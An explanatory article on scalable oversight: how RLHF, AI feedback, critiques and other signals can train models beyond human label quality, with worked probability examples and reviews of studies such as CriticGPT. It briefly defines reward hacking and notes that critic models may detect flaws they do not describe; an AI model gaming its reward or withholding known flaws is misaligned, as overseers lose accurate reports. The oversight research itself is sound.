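# Training AI beyond the limits of human labels with model critiques and other extra signals

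## What human labels can and cannot teach a model

Many AI systems learn from human labels, which are judgements people make about examples used for training. A doctor might grade the disease in a photograph of a retina, or a paid rater might mark a sentence as accurate or inaccurate, or pick the better of two summaries of an article. People who label data make mistakes, and a model that learns to reproduce their labels may learn the mistakes too. Researchers therefore also train on extra signals, meaning any training information other than the human label, such as the result of a program test, a document from a search engine, a rating from another AI system, a written critique of an answer, or the model's own confidence. Researchers can determine partly by experiment and partly by calculation how far these signals can take a model beyond what its human raters know.

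The supervisor is the person or model that provides the labels, and the student is the model that trains on them. Testing whether the student has overtaken the supervisor requires gold labels, which are more trustworthy than the supervisor's because they come from experts, careful checking or an objective test. Labels are gold only relative to the supervision being tested. For example, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested how well people and an AI system check facts, and the gold labels for its 1,918 AI-written sentences came from other, more reliable people.

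### From a judgement to a reward

When each question has one right answer, an algorithm can adjust the student directly until its answers match the labels. This is harder for open-ended writing, because a request for a summary has many acceptable answers and a person needs time to write a good one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that people can rate a model's answers more easily and cheaply than they can write good ones, and that a comparison of two answers provides information that a single demonstration lacks.

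Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that observation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece, to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences between pairs of its answers and fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer and scores them accordingly. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

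A single formula links score and preference, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it in its usual form. For a request x and two answers A and B,

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. If answers A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% will prefer A, and if A leads by two points, 88%. The training penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score has no absolute meaning. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

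In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human rater in supplying preferences, and the later steps stay the same. Lambert traces the term to Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a language model uses a written principle to choose between two answers. Some tasks need no judge, because a verifier, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer, can check the output against an objective criterion and supply the reward directly.

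The hard cases are tasks that lack a verifier and whose outputs people cannot judge reliably. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A second AI system might point to a flaw in a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether the flaw is real. This second system is called the critic, its text is a critique, and the person or model that reads the critique and gives the verdict is the judge. Such methods belong to scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Some researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" may also refer to oversight of a very large number of inputs. Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a person would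 give if they understood all of the system's reasons for an output and could reflect on it without limit. Nobody can collect such labels, so experimenters use labels from the people they can hire.

### Three meanings of "human level"

That substitution makes claims of better-than-human performance ambiguous. "Human level" may mean the accuracy of a single rater, of a majority vote among several raters, or of the best experts with unlimited time. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters from an online pool, filtered for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, matched the gold label 75.1% of the time on average. A majority vote over about 5.5 ratings per sentence matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%, outscoring both the single rater and the majority vote. The scoring could not show whether the AI rater was better than the people behind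 the gold labels, because it counted every disagreement with them as an error.

Most experiments show a model outperforming the single rater or the pool, but don't compare it with the best experts. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how well-known language benchmarks arrived at their human scores. On one test of word meaning, the human score of 80% was an average over individual annotators, none of them a lexicographer. On six other tasks in the same benchmark, five crowdworkers voted on each of 100 test items. The workers on one reading test earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and those on another were told to finish five questions in two minutes. In chess, by contrast, IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

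*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) sets a modest standard by calling a model superhuman if it is more accurate than the average human annotator. It uses only human labels to derive an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. A model meets the standard if its lower bound exceeds the annotator's upper bound.

The best experts, given unlimited time, are also much better than typical experts. In *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), doctors grading retinal photographs agreed with each other 55.4% of the time, and with their own earlier grades of the same photographs only 70.7% of the time. For the test labels, the researchers had three retinal specialists discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers choosing between two summaries agreed with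 one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can spread errors as well as remove them, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. Still, a lone expert's label seems to be much worse than what experts can reach together.

### Why a student can beat its labels

A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from, because independent mistakes in the labels can cancel out when the labels are pooled. Suppose three raters are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

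A student model averages out random label errors, much as a majority vote does, because it fits one rule to many similar cases. Suppose a label has two possible values and chance flips 30% of the labels. Among a hundred similar cases, about seventy labels are still correct, and a student that learns the majority answer will get nearly all hundred right. In a reward model, such flips narrow the gap between two answers' scores but do not reverse it. If 70% of the labels prefer the better answer, its score is still higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

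Guan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small neural network trained on correct labels misclassified 1.01% of the test images. When the researchers changed each training label to one of the nine wrong digits with a probability of 0.5, the error rose only to 2.29%. With a probability of 0.8, it was 8.23%. They corrupted the labels once, before training began, so the network could not average out the noise by seeing the same image repeatedly. The result is less surprising given that, at 80% corruption, the correct digit still receives 20% of the labels and each wrong digit only about 9%. Near 90% corruption that advantage disappears, and the network's error climbed steeply once the labels became extremely unreliable.

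Random errors in labels increase the number of labels needed. A binary label from a rater who is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits of information about the truth, compared with one bit from a rater who is always right. Guan and colleagues propose using this quantity, the mutual information between label and truth, to estimate roughly how many noisy labels replace one clean one. By that estimate, it takes about five labels from the 75% rater.

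A student model also benefits from the order in which it learns. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), a student converged faster on the less noisy of its teacher's labels, and partway through training some of its predictions were better than the labels it was learning from. Further training on those labels then harms the student. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, is meant to exploit gains of this kind.

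All of this depends on the errors being random, as Guan and colleagues state. Random errors differ from case to case and average out, but systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, so the student learns them. Suppose raters label 90% of cases correctly and all mislabel the other 10% in the same way, perhaps because they share a popular misconception about medicine. These labels are more accurate than the ones with 30% random flips, but nothing in the data contradicts the misconception. Taking a majority vote or collecting ten times as many labels would not correct it. The error that remains no matter how much more data of the same kind is added is called the error floor, which theory can make exact.

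Real raters make both independent and shared errors. Jain and colleagues' raters were each right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of five was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 90% of the time. Both of their figures fit a crude model in which everyone fails on 19% of the sentences and each rater is right 93% of the time on the rest. Sentences surely vary in difficulty more gradually than that, but under this model even a vote among a thousand raters would be right only 81% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found a smaller shortfall. A vote among three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, while independent errors would have given 81%. Some of that gap may be due to the researchers' own inconsistency.

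### Shared tastes and coarse labels

Raters favour answers that look good, and in preference comparisons this shared taste does the same damage as a shared misconception. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively a model answered and compared the errors that crowdworkers found with those that experts found. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The instruction to be less assertive also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed more than the tone, but the comparison with experts still suggests that crowdworkers trusted assertive answers too much. Shah and colleagues describe a similar bias towards length, in which reward models favour longer responses and raters who are tired or find the task too hard may treat length as a sign of quality.

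The formula for reward models builds this kind of rater preference into the training target. If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, in favour of the false answer. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't remove it. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process, and that a final evaluation by the same group of raters cannot show whether their judgements capture what the developers care about. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward while the real quality of its work stalls or falls.

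A correct label can also be too coarse to show which difference mattered. A preference for B over A doesn't show whether A contained a wrong date or B merely read better, so the model being trained gets no direct signal about which quality earned the reward. Shah and colleagues say a comparison provides at most one bit of information, or slightly more if raters may declare a draw. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and were unanimous on another, but with a single label per pair, the two would look alike in training. The even split itself could come from careless raters, summaries of equal merit, or two groups who want different things from a summary.

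Many labelling interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce the reply to a simple choice between answers before training. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The labels also omit why raters preferred an answer, which may be more valuable than how strongly they preferred it.

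An extra signal that reduces one problem with human labels, whether random error, systematic preference or coarseness, can leave another unchanged or make it worse. As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human preference data "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data the reverse. Human data can be "low-bias" only in a relative sense, since crowdworkers favor assertive prose, but on his rule an AI judge would make the labels more consistent while adding its own biases. The usual check would not reveal whether the AI judge had improved on the human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) rounded a graded AI preference, such as 0.6 against 0.4, to a plain choice and counted it as correct if it matched the human one, so an AI judge that avoided a human mistake would be marked wrong. Retrieved evidence can expose a confident falsehood, but if the rater still returns only a preference, the label is as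 coarse as before. A critique can identify a wrong date, but a fluent critique may win over the judge just as a fluent answer does. The choice of signal therefore depends on which of the three problems the labels have and whether the signal reduces it.

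## Deciding whether an extra signal can raise the ceiling

An extra signal can raise the ceiling only if it carries information that more human labels would not. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, tried to prove when that happens. The proof establishes less than he claims, but his formulation of the problem is useful, and the gaps in the proof suggest what to measure.

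He treats human supervision as a channel in the information-theory sense, where a message goes in and a possibly damaged copy comes out. The message is the target Y (the right answer or the true quality of an output), and the copy is the human label H. The student sees inputs and labels but never Y. His three forms of damage are new names for familiar problems. Annotation noise is random error, preference distortion is systematic error, and semantic compression is coarseness, where different targets get the same label.

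### The error-floor theorem

The theorem compares two averages. The true risk R(f) is the average loss of a student f measured against the target, and the human risk R_H(f) is its average loss measured against the labels. Training can only push down the human risk. The excess risk is the distance between a student's true risk and the lowest true risk that any student of the same kind could reach. Rodriguez Dominguez makes three assumptions:

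1. All the information about Y that is available in training passes through the human labels.
2. With unlimited data, training reaches the lowest possible human risk.
3. Every student that minimises the human risk has an excess risk of at least γ, and γ is greater than zero.

The excess risk therefore never settles below γ, however much data the developers add. By assumption 2, the trained student approaches a minimiser of the human risk, and by assumption 3, every such minimiser is at least γ worse than the best student. A continuity condition ensures that the trained student has the same gap of at least γ in the limit.

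Assumption 3 already contains the theorem's conclusion. It amounts to assuming that the labels reward the wrong student, and the theorem adds that a student trained perfectly on those labels will be the wrong one. The proof doesn't use assumption 1. Rodriguez Dominguez also derives floors in six mathematical frameworks and treats their agreement as support, but several of them assume the gap rather than derive it. The PAC-Bayesian version, for example, assumes that the minimisers of the human loss fall short by a positive amount. We therefore need to know when assumption 3 holds, and the answer differs for each of his three kinds of damage.

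### Random errors and the number of labels

Random errors need not create a floor. Suppose the label is yes or no and chance flips it with probability ε. A student that is right about the target disagrees with the label when a flip occurs, and a student that is wrong disagrees when no flip occurs, so

R_H(f) = ε(1 − R(f)) + (1 − ε)R(f) = ε + (1 − 2ε)R(f).

If 30% of the labels are flipped, a perfect student disagrees with 30% of them, and a student that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 34%. As long as ε is below one half, the student with the lowest human risk also has the lowest true risk, and γ is zero. This still holds if the flip rate varies from case to case, provided it stays below one half and the student is flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately. If the rate exceeds one half on some kind of case, most labels there are wrong and the error is systematic.

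The information-theoretic version of the theorem fails in a related way. It relies on the data-processing inequality, by which processing a message cannot increase the information it holds about its source. If the student learns about Y only through H, then I(Y; student) ≤ I(Y; H), where I is mutual information. A student needs a minimum amount of information about Y to reach a low error rate, so a limit on that information also limits its accuracy.

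However, Rodriguez Dominguez calculates the right-hand side from a single label, while a student learns from many. A yes-or-no label from the rater who is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits. If both answers are equally common, a student with error rate D needs at least 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) bits, so with 0.19 bits its error rate can't be lower than 25%, the same as the rater's. If this bound held for trained students, no student could be more accurate than its rater. For the handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted, the same calculation gives a minimum error rate of about 50%, but the network that Guan and colleagues trained on them had an error rate of 2.29%.

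The bound can be repaired by counting the information in all the labels together. When errors are random, each further label adds information about the rule that links inputs to answers until there is enough to learn it, but when raters share the same errors, the total levels off before then. The causal framework, one of the six, comes close to this account. Suppose that on certain inputs the raters give the same labels whatever the truth is. For example, lawyers might approve a clause on page 3,000 whether or not it contradicts one on page 12. No number of such labels can separate the good clauses from the bad. If a fraction p of the clauses are good and nothing else distinguishes them, even the best possible guess is wrong at least as often as the smaller of p and 1 − p.

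A student may avoid even this floor. Raters who can check two-digit sums but not twelve-digit ones may still teach a student to add, and the student then gets the long sums right. The causal theorem rules this out only in the worst case. Under the theorem, some possible world consistent with the labels has a floor, but the actual world may not have one.

### When bias does no harm

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, Rodriguez Dominguez writes the raters' utility as the true utility plus a bias, U_H = U + B. He claims in Theorem 7 that whenever the bias varies between behaviours, the behaviour raters like best is strictly worse than the truly best one. This is false. If the bias equals the true utility, then U_H = 2U, and the bias varies, but doubling every score doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. More generally, raters can exaggerate good qualities or misjudge the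 order of bad answers and still prefer the best behaviour. The proof shows that the raters' favourite has at least as much bias as the truly best behaviour, then appeals to symmetry to assume the reverse, which does not follow.

Bias does harm when it changes which answer is rated highest. Suppose a hesitant true answer is worth 2 and a confident false one is worth 1. If raters add 2 points for confidence, the false answer wins by 3 to 2. A developer needs to know whether the raters' errors favor worse answers by enough to rank them above better ones.

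### Counting what each signal adds

The most useful part of the paper is a standard identity, the chain rule for mutual information. With H for the human label, M for a signal from a model and A for an auxiliary signal from outside, such as a program test or a retrieved document,

I(Y; H, M, A) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; M | H) + I(Y; A | H, M).

The term I(Y; M | H) is the information that M adds about the target Y once the human label H is known. A less accurate signal can add more information than a more accurate one. If people are right 80% of the time, a model that copies their labels is also right 80% of the time but adds nothing. A model that is right only 70% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, adds about 0.08 bits per item.

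However, more information does not guarantee better verdicts. When that 70% model disagrees with the person, the person is still right 63% of the time, so the best policy on a single item is to ignore the model, and the error rate stays at 20%. If two independent models of the same quality both disagreed with the person, they would be right 58% of the time, so their verdict should be used instead. Rodriguez Dominguez argues that, under a mild condition, the floor falls strictly whenever the auxiliary signal adds information. But this floor is a lower bound on the error, so the error itself may not change when the floor falls.

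He uses the chain rule to distinguish three regimes. With human labels only, noise, preference distortion and semantic compression all remain. Adding model signals can average out the noise, but he holds that they "do not introduce fundamentally new information" about the target, so the other two may persist. Adding outside signals can lower the floor further, and the floor vanishes if the outside signal fully determines the target, as the known answer to a sum does.

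His verdict on the middle regime doesn't follow from his own formula, because the chain rule doesn't require I(Y; M | H) to be zero. Whether it is zero depends on where the model signal's information came from, and it is zero when the signal derives entirely from the human labels. A reward model trained from scratch on those labels adds nothing to the full set, although its score for one item may improve on that item's own label by drawing on the others. But a language model trained on medical textbooks can add information to a crowdworker's labels of medical claims. The paper's own experiments even use a small language model's score as the auxiliary signal.

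### What a model can add by thinking

A critique can contain something new if the critic has learned from sources that the rater never saw. It is harder to see how a critique could help when the critic and rater have the same document and background knowledge. By the data-processing inequality, a critique computed from a contract contains no information about the contract's validity that wasn't already in the contract. The same objection applies to all synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generates.

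The inequality, however, ignores the computation needed to use information. An intercepted message in cipher has high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a general who cannot decrypt it learns nothing about them from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore measures information relative to a set of predictors that the observer is able to use, and by that measure decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) more cautiously describes the transformation as making existing information easier to use without creating any. This difference in wording doesn't matter for oversight. The contradiction between page 12 and page 3,000 was already in the contract, but the lawyer, who has one afternoon, can use it only after the critic has put the two clauses side by side.

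Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) develop the reply further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Their leading example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit in a short description, so by the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it plays better than any human. They also prove that a fixed procedure can increase information for an observer with limited computing time. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no feasible program can distinguish from a random one. For an observer with unlimited computing time, the string contains only the seed's information, but for a limited observer it contains nearly as much information as a random string of the same length.

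Those bits are useless because nobody can learn anything from them except that they look random. So Finzi and colleagues separate random content from learnable structure, which they call epiplexity. They trained language models to predict the result of running each of three simple rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. The models learned the first rule's patterns at once and never learned to predict the second rule's results. The third rule produced a mixture, which the models kept learning from as training continued. The three rules were almost equally simple and used the same amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues warn that even learnable structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. A critic may therefore think for an hour without producing anything a judge can use.

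Computation does not correct its own errors either. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a test in which systems had to recover the mechanism that generated a set of observations. Repeated training on self-generated evidence kept the system consistent with itself, but its accuracy on outside data stayed nearly flat. When an independent verifier checked each round and the system could choose its own queries, it recovered the right mechanism every time, in about five cycles on average. The problem was small and artificial and the verifier was perfect, so the test shows how much an outside check helps under the most favourable conditions.

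### Checking is sometimes easier than producing

Computation helps most where checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a formal reason to expect this in language models. Computing the probability a model assigns to a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

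*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference, which it calls the generation-verification gap. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and then scored them. The gap is the accuracy of the answers that scored well enough to keep, minus the accuracy of the full set. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, 8.8% of a 72-billion-parameter model's attempts were correct, compared with about 26% of the attempts it kept. Models a tenth of that size or smaller gained nothing, even though checking a finished Sudoku takes only a few comparisons. On trivia questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer rarely benefits from inspecting its own guess, the gap was under one percentage point at every model size.

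The gain also ran out when Song and colleagues trained models on the answers they had kept and repeated the process. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. They used models from 2024, so the model sizes at which checking begins to help are out of date. The reason for the plateau is more general. A model that filters its own answers without gaining new knowledge can improve only as far as it can already recognise good answers.

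Facts are more promising when somebody else supplies the candidate answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. They saw the same pattern when they asked GPT 5.4, a much stronger model, about basketball scores from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted a true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. A model that could recall half the scores and guessed at random on the rest would average 75% on the yes-or-no questions. GPT 5.4 averaged 84%, so it recognised some scores that it couldn't recall.

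Longer reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy on these questions, which suggests that the model's advantage came from what it had read. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they retrained models on an updated fact, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. A critic with this fault would approve both an out-of-date claim and its correction.

A model's critique may help for two different reasons, and a developer should know which one applies. On a legal or mathematical task, the critic may do work the rater had no time for, and more computation may help. On a factual task, the critic must either have learned the fact or be able to look it up.

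### Errors that models share

Whatever a model adds depends on its errors differing from those of the other supervisors, and agreement alone is a poor guide to that. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% even if their errors are independent, so they match on 82% by chance. Error consistency, a measure that researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people, removes this part:

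k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies, and c_obs is the observed share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. A k of zero means the errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a k of one means they fall on the same questions. If the two 90% models match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. The formula applies equally to a person and a model, whose error overlap determines how far they can usefully share rating work.

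Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refine the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their top choices. The observed agreement becomes the average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o)p₂(o), where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models assign to option o. For the chance level, they assume that each model spreads the probability it doesn't give to the correct option evenly over the wrong ones.

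Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Using a judge and a student from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that the judge is independent.

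Strong students trained on labels from weaker models also gained less on tasks where the two made similar errors. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more alike as capability rose. All these similarity figures come from multiple-choice tests, and the links are correlations, since nobody has a way to make one model less similar to another while holding its ability fixed.

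Newer models show the same tendency. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each more than 90% accurate on stock-market closing prices, failed together more than twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. A second model can still catch most of the first one's errors under such a correlation. If each were wrong on 5% of questions, independent errors would make both fail on 0.25%, and doubling this gives 0.5%. The second model would then be right on 90% of the questions the first got wrong. Correlated errors make a second opinion less valuable but not necessarily useless, and the fraction of errors it catches is more informative than the correlation.

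### Comparing the candidates

An alternative to adding a signal is to ask the same people for fuller answers. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) compared hard labels, which name one class, with soft labels, which give a probability for every class. They counted how many comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z" each kind of label implies. For ten images and ten classes, hard labels imply 180 comparisons and soft labels 900. They assume that a soft label over k classes costs about k times as much as a hard one, so in this example soft labels would cost ten times as much for five times the comparisons. The extra cost may be worth paying when images are scarce, but it isn't when they are plentiful. Soft labels make the supervision less coarse, but a rater's misconceptions will still show up in the probabilities.

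*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys signals that need less human effort. It notes that rewards generally suffer more from poor calibration, correlated errors and exploitation the less they depend on independent evidence. A reward based on the learner's own confidence is the extreme case. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the majority among a model's own answers as the training target, and on three test sets that majority was more accurate than a typical single answer. Because the method uses no outside information, it cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

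| Signal | Source of its information | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | The same raters' knowledge | Paid time for every item | Shared misconceptions survive |
| Soft or graded human labels | Doubts and near misses that a single choice leaves out | More time per item | Same misconceptions, and poor estimates of one's own certainty |
| Expert labels | Training and time that ordinary raters lack | Highest price per item | Experts disagree, and a lone expert slips |
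| Program test or known answer | Running the program, or a reference prepared in advance | Preparing the tests or answers; each check is then cheap | Wrong work that the tests fail to catch |
| Outcome in an environment, such as a won game | The environment's response to an action | Building and running the environment | Success by luck, or a simulation unlike the real setting |
| Retrieved evidence | Documents that the rater may not know | Searching and reading | False, outdated or irrelevant documents |
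| Reward model score | The human labels behind it, plus any earlier training | Collecting labels once; each score is then cheap | The raters' tastes, and odd scores on unfamiliar outputs |
| AI rating | The judge's training data and computation | Computing time | Favouring outputs from models like itself |
| Model critique | The critic's training data and computation | Computing time, plus the judge's reading time | Invented flaws, missed flaws and persuasive mistakes |
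| Learner's own confidence | What the learner already knows | Extra answers to each question | Confident errors that training reinforces |

### A test on a gold-labelled sample

These general patterns can narrow the choice, but a developer has to measure whether a signal adds anything to a particular set of labels. The measurement starts with a random sample of the training tasks, a gold label for each item, and labels from several ordinary raters working separately. The gold labels must not come from the signal's own source. If experts settle every question with one encyclopedia and the search tool retrieves pages from it, the tool will look better than it is. The sample also has to contain enough human errors to estimate what share of them the signal catches. With 500 items and a 20% error rate, there are about 100 errors, and the estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either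 way.

Next, the developer sorts the human errors. Errors are mostly random when individual raters slip but the majority is right. A wrong majority may reflect a systematic error, though a small panel can also be wrong by chance. If raters are independent and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is wrong on 10% of items with a panel of five and 2% with a panel of fifteen. The developer can therefore separate random errors from systematic ones by asking more people about the suspicious items. To assess coarse labels, experts mark which part of an output is wrong, and the developer checks how often the original label could have led the student to that part.

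The next step is to test the signal on the items that people got wrong. Suppose the majority of raters errs on 150 of 1,000 yes-or-no items. Signal P is right on 85% of all items, but on only 15 of those 150. Signal Q is right on 80% of all items, including 90 of the 150. Q is less accurate overall, but it catches 60% of the raters' errors, while P catches 10%. P's errors also overlap more with the raters' errors, so its error consistency with them is 0.88, compared with 0.21 for Q.

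Q is also wrong on 140 items that people got right, so replacing the human label with Q's wherever they disagree would lower accuracy from 85% to 80%. Sending the 230 disagreements to an expert who judges them correctly would catch 90 human errors and raise accuracy to 94%. If the same expert checked 230 random items instead, they would find about 35 errors. Q's value therefore depends on having a way to tell its good objections from its bad ones, such as an expert, a test, or a reliable measure of Q's confidence.

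A developer can also estimate the term I(Y; M | H) directly by training one simple model to predict the gold label from the human labels alone and another to predict it from the human labels and the signal together. The difference between their average base-2 log losses on held-out items estimates how many usable bits the signal adds for models of that type. *Data Checklist* describes a measure of this kind that discounts what other attributes already reveal. The developer should make a separate estimate for systematic errors, because a signal that helps only with random errors saves labelling money but doesn't lower the error floor.

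A critique can change a label only through the judge who reads it. The developer therefore also has to score the judge's verdicts with and without the critique, both on items that people got right and on items they got wrong.

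## Improving labels with model-written critiques

In the basic procedure, a model answers a question, a critic lists possible flaws in the answer, and a judge checks the list and gives a verdict, such as "incorrect" or 3 out of 7. The learner then trains on that verdict, directly or through a reward model. Developers can also feed the critique's text to the reward model or train the learner on it.

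Suppose a model writes a program that should return the largest number in a list. The rater tries it on 4, 9 and 2, gets 9, and is about to approve it. A critic model then writes that the program uses zero as its starting maximum, so it will return 0 for the list −3, −1. The rater runs that list, sees the wrong result and marks the program incorrect, so training doesn't reward the bug.

### When a claimed flaw is easier to check than to find

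A critique saves the judge from having to search for a flaw. A lawyer checking a 3,000-page contract for contradictions has about 4.5 million pairs of pages to compare, and a critic can point to a single pair to check. Similarly, the rater might have tried dozens of lists without including one made up entirely of negative numbers.

Critiques are better at stopping a judge from approving bad answers than at confirming good ones, because one confirmed flaw proves an answer wrong, but an answer may still be wrong when the critic finds nothing. They are also less conclusive when the label is a preference between two answers, because a flaw in answer A doesn't show that B is better.

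Some objections are as hard to check as the original answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives the example of a plan to solve climate change. Checking the plan may raise hard economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change. A critique also helps little if the flaw is spread over many parts of a program, if the critic can't put it into words, or if raters disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a critique makes a false claim about a program, a judge who can't run the program may have to trace it line by line to dismiss the claim, which is the work the critique was supposed to save.

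### Early tests on summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. For each request, they obtained a model's summary, an honest human summary, and a misleading human summary with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labelers then listed as many flaws as they could. Half worked unaided, and the other half could adopt, edit or ignore eight critiques from the model that had written the first summary.

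Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time (the standard error on each figure is five percentage points). That is an increase of two-thirds, although the paper's summary gives it as 50%. The number of valid criticisms per misleading summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so labelers were not simply accepting everything the model suggested.

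Assistance also lowered the average rating of the model's summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no gold labels, so the lower ratings may be more accurate or merely harsher. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor flaws and omissions, and the task was easy enough for people to do unaided in about ten minutes.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether critics mention every flaw they can detect. They had a model generate two summaries, then picked the better one using either the model's own estimate of the probability that each summary was flawed or how severe people rated the flaws its critiques described. Selecting by probability gave better summaries, and the difference remained in larger models. The model may have detected flaws that it failed to describe, or it may have relied on superficial clues such as writing style.

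### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied model-written critiques to Python code instead of summaries. ChatGPT had written the code for real requests. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write the critiques. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had caught it. McAleese and colleagues used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

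For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

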